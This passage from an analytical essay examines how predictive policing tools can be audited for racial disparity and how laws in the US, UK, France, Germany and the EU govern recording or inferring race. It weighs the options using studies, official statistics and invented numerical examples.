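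Records from everyday use are worse. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined visits to PredPol boxes and to the zones of LASER, a separate programme aimed at gun violence. Much of the recorded time came from cars that were out of service or driving past. The automatic location records did not match officers' typed entries. Officers seemed to start very few encounters themselves in these areas. A small share of visits were long or repeated, but the inspector general usually could not tell whether the programmes had prompted them.

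An auditor who took those logs at face value would count a parked, unused car as patrol. This would lower the apparent number of arrests per hour, and it would distort the racial comparison if such cars were more common in some neighbourhoods than in others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data to predict where crimes will occur* (2019), the inspector general could not determine whether PredPol had helped to reduce crime, and seven months later the department announced changes to the programme.

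### Arrests in richer and poorer areas

Some researchers have used forecasts to check on the police rather than to direct them. In 2022 Rotaru and colleagues published a program that learns how crimes in one part of Chicago tend to precede crimes in others. It predicts violent and property crime about a week ahead in squares roughly 1,000 feet across, and it predicts arrests separately.

Rotaru and colleagues raised the crime rate in their model by 10%. Predicted arrests rose by about 15% in the best-off quarter of neighbourhoods and fell by more than 30% in the rest of the city. Police records showed a similar pattern. Between late winter and summer, when crime goes up, arrests per crime rose in wealthier areas and fell elsewhere. The researchers concluded that when crime strains police resources, wealthier neighbourhoods draw officers away from poorer ones.

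They ranked Chicago's neighbourhoods by a hardship index, which combines poverty, unemployment, crowded housing, education, age and income, but did not measure race. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), a study of how people interpreted the tool, therefore describes the bias as socioeconomic. It also notes that no police department had deployed the tool.

Hardship and race overlap in Chicago, but one can't replace the other. Suppose two equally poor neighbourhoods have the same number of arrests, and a rise in crime cuts arrests by 50% in the Black one and 10% in the white one. An analysis by hardship would show a 30% fall for poor areas, and the result would be the same if the figures were reversed. The researchers also had no data on where officers were, so they inferred that officers moved. Arrests could also fall in poor areas because detectives are overloaded or witnesses stop cooperating.

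*How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, another study of Chicago, does include ethnicity. It calculates the forecasting error in each neighbourhood, which is the difference between predicted and recorded crime, and divides it among ethnic groups by their share of residents. If a forecast predicts 10 robberies in a neighbourhood that is 80% Black and police record 6, the excess is 4, and the study assigns 3.2 of it to Black residents as potential over-policing.

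This measure, like the comparison of patrols with recorded crime, relies on police records being accurate. A forecast that exactly reproduced biased records would show no errors, while one that corrected the bias would appear to under-predict crime in the neighbourhood where police record too much of it.

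## Deciding whether to record race, infer it or leave it out

Laws on what police may record affect what an auditor can learn about a forecast. Governments have three broad options. They can require officers to record race, keep it out of police files, or leave auditors to infer it.

In an invented town of 1,000 Black and 4,000 white residents, police stop 10% of Black people and 5% of white people wherever they live. One neighbourhood has 800 of the Black residents and 200 of the white ones. If officers ask the people they stop for their race, 30% of the Black people and 15% of the white people decline to answer.

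| What happens to race | Black stop rate | White stop rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers record it correctly | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |
| Officers ask, and some people decline | 7% | 4.3% | 1.6 |
| Police leave it out, and an auditor infers it from the neighbourhood by probability weighting | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.5 |
| Police leave it out, and nobody infers it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### American rules on what officers perceive

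A 2015 California law requires officers to report every stop, including those that end without a ticket. According to the text in the legal database Counsel Stack in May 2026, they must record the time, place, reason and result of each stop, along with the person's perceived race. Officers must judge race from their own observation and may not ask. According to a draft report from the California Attorney General (2026), 535 agencies made 5,487,275 stops in 2025, 8% more than the year before.

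Because officers may not ask people their race, every entry is an officer's perception, and nobody can leave a blank by declining to answer. The field is suitable for comparing people whom police have already stopped, as in the search tests that Gaebler and Goel ran on California data, but not for comparisons with the census. The law also bars agencies from sending the state the names of people stopped, so outsiders can't use surnames to look for false entries, as reporters did in Texas.

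Kher and Hardin compare California's wording with similar bills introduced in New York in 2015 and Tennessee in 2020. Both bills also rely on the officer's perception, but they only exempt the person stopped from supplying the information, which doesn't clearly stop an officer from asking for it. Tennessee's bill covers only traffic violations and also lists religion, which an officer can rarely see.

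Texas troopers' mislabelling of drivers' race became a scandal in 2015. State law has officers record the race a driver states and use their own judgement only if the driver doesn't state one. This should prevent some false entries, but an auditor may not be able to tell which entries came from drivers and which from officers' judgement.

Federal statistics follow a standard that favors self-identification. According to Finlay and colleagues, the White House budget office's 2024 revision calls for one question on race and ethnicity, lets people give several answers, and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category. State and local justice agencies don't have to follow the standard, and few are close to doing so. Most of their record systems accept only one answer. Of the 23 state prison systems that Finlay and colleagues examined, six had no Hispanic category. A separate review of 13 states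 found that only one state's prison department followed the federal guidelines for recording race.

The new categories could change the measured disparities in police stops even if policing stays the same. If 10,000 residents of a town count as white and police record 500 stops of white people, the white stop rate is 5%. If 1,000 of those residents then choose the Middle Eastern or North African category in the census, the same 500 stops produce a white stop rate of 5.6%. The rate for the new group would be zero because the police form has no box for it.

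### Asking people in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales ask the people they search to define their own ethnicity, though nobody has to answer, and officers also record the ethnicity they observe. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025) covers 528,582 searches in the year to March 2025. Self-defined ethnicity was missing from 18% of the records, partly because some people declined to answer and some officers didn't ask. That was up from 4% in the year to March 2011 but down from a peak of 21% in the year to March 2023.

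Stated ethnicity is missing more often for some search powers. StopWatch, a group that campaigns on stop and search, reports that London's Metropolitan Police had a stated ethnicity for only 54 of the 98 people (55%) it searched under one terrorism power in the year to March 2026. In 2011 the figure was 93%.

Because officers record their own observation too, the Home Office can fill most of the gaps. This cuts the share of searches of people with no known ethnicity from 18.4% to 1.5%, and it changes the results:

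| Measure, year to March 2025 | Self-defined ethnicity only | Officer's observation fills the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Black search rate relative to white | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Asian search rate relative to white | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Black people searched by the Metropolitan Police | 29,018 | 45,438 |
| White people searched by the Metropolitan Police | 31,601 | 43,233 |

The missing race entries were clearly not random. An auditor who dropped those records would report that London's police searched more white people than Black people, and would understate the national disparity by about a fifth.

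The combined figures may overcount Black people. Officers' codes have no "Mixed" option, so officers may have recorded some people of mixed ethnicity as Black, while the census counts them as mixed. Filling the gaps added 16,420 people to the Metropolitan Police's Black total. If 14% of them would have called themselves mixed, and nothing else changed, the white total would again be larger than the Black total. The disparity per resident would still be large, since London has about four white residents for every Black one.

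Few other countries could publish this much detail. The Black search rate was 7.2 times the white rate for offensive weapons, 4.6 times for drugs and 1.3 times for criminal damage. Officers found something on 29.9% of the Black people they searched and 28.4% of the white people, so a simple outcome test gives no sign that they search Black people on weaker evidence. An auditor needs ethnicity on each record to calculate these rates.

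Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (February 2025) found that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive tools, 32 of them to forecast places and 11 to forecast people. Amnesty called for a ban, arguing that the tools learn from practices such as stop and search that already fall most heavily on Black people. The report's count doesn't measure how much racial disparity any of the tools adds.

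In principle, a British auditor could measure that by comparing the ethnicity of people searched inside and outside the forecast areas, but the recorded locations may be inaccurate. Several forces told the Home Office that officers can type in the place by hand, or that the coordinates may come from a nearby address. An error of 100 metres would put many searches in the wrong area if the forecast areas were the size of PredPol's boxes.

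### France and Germany

French law bans collecting data on race or ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions. In 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a clause that would have made it easier to collect such data for studies of diversity and discrimination. It held that these studies could use objective facts but could not be based on ethnic origin or race, because the constitution guarantees equality without distinction of origin or race. Researchers can therefore ask where people and their parents were born, and what nationality they had at birth. They can also ask about people's experiences, including how they think others see them.

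Two French studies used perceived race or origin to measure disparities in police identity checks. In 2016 France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, surveyed more than 5,000 people. Of the young men who said others saw them as Black or Arab, 80% had been checked in the previous five years, compared with 16% of everyone else. The comparison group includes women and older people, so age and sex account for part of the gap. In an earlier study, Fabien Jobard and René Lévy posted observers around two Paris stations to note the apparent origin of passers-by and of more than 500 people whom police checked. Black people were about six times as likely as white people to be checked, and Arab people more than seven times as likely.

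The Paris method solves two problems, since it measures perceived race and counts the people present instead of residents. But it needs observers on every street it covers, so nobody could use it to audit a city's forecasts every year.

Germany has no equivalent constitutional ruling. Its reluctance to record race stems largely from the Nazi state's use of population records, and European data protection law also limits collection. German police statistics divide suspects into Germans and non-Germans. The national household survey records migration background, meaning that a person or at least one of their parents did not acquire German citizenship at birth. A Black German whose parents were both German citizens from birth therefore has no migration background.

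Using nationality or migration background in place of race can hide most of a disparity. In a hypothetical city with 2,000 Black and 8,000 white residents, police check 20% of Black people and 5% of white people, a ratio of 4, regardless of nationality or migration background. If 500 residents of each race are foreign nationals, police check 12.5% of foreigners and 7.5% of citizens, a ratio of 1.7. If 1,200 Black and 1,000 white residents have a migration background, the ratio between people with and without one is 2.0.

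An auditor of a place-based forecast in either country faces the same dilution, because the small-area statistics cover nationality and birthplace but not race. Surveys of individuals provide some of the missing information. In 2023 a German expert council on migration reported that people who thought they looked foreign were about twice as likely as others to say that police had checked them.

A lack of statistics can also help a government avoid the question of whether its police discriminate. In 2020 Germany's interior ministry dropped a planned study of racial profiling, saying the practice was already illegal. In 2023 France's highest administrative court relied on surveys and testimony to conclude that discriminatory identity checks were not isolated incidents, although police kept no record of how many checks they made. It refused to order the reforms that campaigners wanted. Surveys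 and testimony can therefore reveal a disparity without official race data, but it is hard to measure its size or tell whether a new forecast has changed it.

### European rules on prediction and sensitive data

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by their level of risk, has banned some person-based forecasts since February 2025. Article 5 forbids using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality assessment. Police may still use AI to support a human judgement that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because of the word "solely", a force that had analysts pick the final names by hand, as Pasco County did, could argue that its list fell outside the ban. Forecasts of places generally fall outside it too.

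Other tools that assess a person's risk of offending count as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing their data for bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. The high-risk deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

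The same regulation changed the rules on using race data to look for bias. European law protects data on racial or ethnic origin most strictly, as one of its "special categories". The 2024 Act let the makers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that since 27 July 2026 this permission has covered the makers and users of all AI systems and models. A police force that uses a place-based forecast may now rely on this permission, if the forecast counts as AI.

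The European Commission also wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the stricter wording, according to the National Law Review, and the legislators kept it. Article 4a of the EU AI Act therefore allows the processing only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate.

How that condition applies to forecasts probably depends on the country. Ireland's census asks about ethnicity, so an auditor there could check a forecast map against area figures and would struggle to show a strict need for personal data. The need is easier to show in France, where no such figures exist. Article 4a permits processing but doesn't oblige a force to collect anything, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's separate data protection rules for police still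 apply.

These rules also apply to inferred race. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact gets the same protection as the fact itself. An auditor who runs surnames through a program such as BISG to guess people's ethnicity would therefore be processing special category data.

### Disparate impact in American law

American law puts fewer limits on collecting or inferring race, but the federal government now gives less weight to the resulting measurements. A disparate-impact claim alleges that a seemingly neutral practice harms one racial group more than another without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. An exposure ratio like the 1.65 in the invented city is typical evidence for such a claim.

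In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules their lowest priority. That December the Justice Department removed these rules from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, including most police departments. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private citizens could not sue under the disparate-impact rules, so federal enforcement had been the main way to use them against a police department.

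Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and some states, such as Illinois, allow claims based on effects alone. Under federal law, though, a test of whether officers need less suspicion to act against Black drivers is now more useful than proof that a forecast sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods. Unequal patrolling is the kind of disparity that place-based forecasts are most likely to produce.

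### The case for and against racial records

The case for recording race is mostly practical. A city that keeps no race data can't find a disparity or tell whether a reform has reduced one. The Indianapolis researchers could equalise patrols across racial groups only because they had census figures for each square. Critics of recording race argue that the categories themselves do harm.

*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) describes this choice as a dilemma. If a system ignores race, it learns the inequality already in its data and passes it on. If it uses race, it treats as fixed a set of categories that governments created to rank people. The paper's history of these categories supports the second point. The US census added "quadroon" in 1890, dropped its mixed-race categories in 1900, brought one back in 1910 and removed it for good in 1930, when it classified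 anyone with any known African ancestry as "Negro". In 1923 the Supreme Court held that an Indian man was Caucasian but not white, and so could not become a citizen.

Finlay and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's racial identity can shift over their lives, perhaps partly because of how the justice system treats them. If so, self-reported race is partly a result of the policing that the auditor wants to measure.

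Benthall and Haynes propose that a program look for segregation directly, by finding groups of people who live apart or rarely mix, and that designers then even out the system's effects across those groups without naming any race. Applied to patrols, this might reveal that one cluster of neighbourhoods gets twice the police time of another. The method would avoid attaching racial labels to people, and it could catch divisions that the official categories miss. But residents who believe that police target them for being Black would learn only that "cluster 2" gets more patrols, and someone would still have to find out who lives there. The method also misses discrimination within an integrated street.

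The older worry about recording race is that the data will be misused. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which helped the army remove them to camps. Those counts contained no names, so publishing only statistics does not fully protect people. A race field in a police database is even easier to misuse, because the officers who hold it also decide whom to stop, and a later version of the software could use it as an input.

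A different objection to inferring race is that the person never gave the information and usually doesn't know the label exists, so they can't correct it. Many of the labels are also wrong, especially for Asian people and for Black people in mostly white areas. The strength of this objection depends on how the guess is used. A 14% probability that adds 0.14 to a citywide total and is then discarded does little to the person, but the word "white" in their police file could stay there for years, as officers' mistakes already do in court records. Threshold classification produces labels that are easy to copy into a file, which is another reason to prefer probability weighting.

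Officers form an impression of people's race even when they don't have to record it, so leaving race out does not spare people from classification. The California rule makes officers write down a judgement they have already made. That seems a strong argument for recording perceived race at stops, where the audit is testing the officer's judgement. The argument is much weaker for a list of named people scored by a computer, because there the auditor mainly needs to know which groups bear the burden.

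### Linkage by a trusted third party

For lists of named people, an auditor can keep race out of police files and still measure disparities. An outside body that already holds people's own answers about race does the matching:

1. The police send it the names, birth dates, addresses and scores.
2. It matches each person to their census or survey answer and removes the names.
3. Approved researchers analyse the matched records in a secure facility.
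4. Reviewers check each result before release, and only totals leave.

The police never learn anyone's race from the process, and the researchers need not learn anyone's name. Finlay and colleagues used a similar process. They worked with a database of justice records run jointly by the University of Michigan and the US Census Bureau, which researchers use through secure federal data centres, and a review board at the Bureau approved the published figures. Nobody has yet published an audit of a crime forecast done this way, but the method would suit a list such as Chicago's. The released table could show how many people of each race had high scores, and how many of those later became victims or suspects in a shooting.

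Published totals can reveal an individual's race. If a department reports that 40 of the 120 people on its list are Black, and a month later that 41 of 121 are, anyone who knows who joined the list can tell that the new person is Black. The linking body can prevent this by publishing less often, hiding small numbers or adding random noise, but each of these makes the audit less precise.

Linkage also misses many undocumented immigrants, and it can't show how officers see the people on the list.

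Linkage adds little to place-based forecasts, because a box on the map has no name to match and the census already gives totals for the area around it. It also adds little for stops that end without a ticket, because police often take no name. Requiring officers to collect names so that a statistics agency could look up race would add people who had done nothing wrong to police databases. For these stops, the choice is still between recording the officer's perception of race and having no individual race data.
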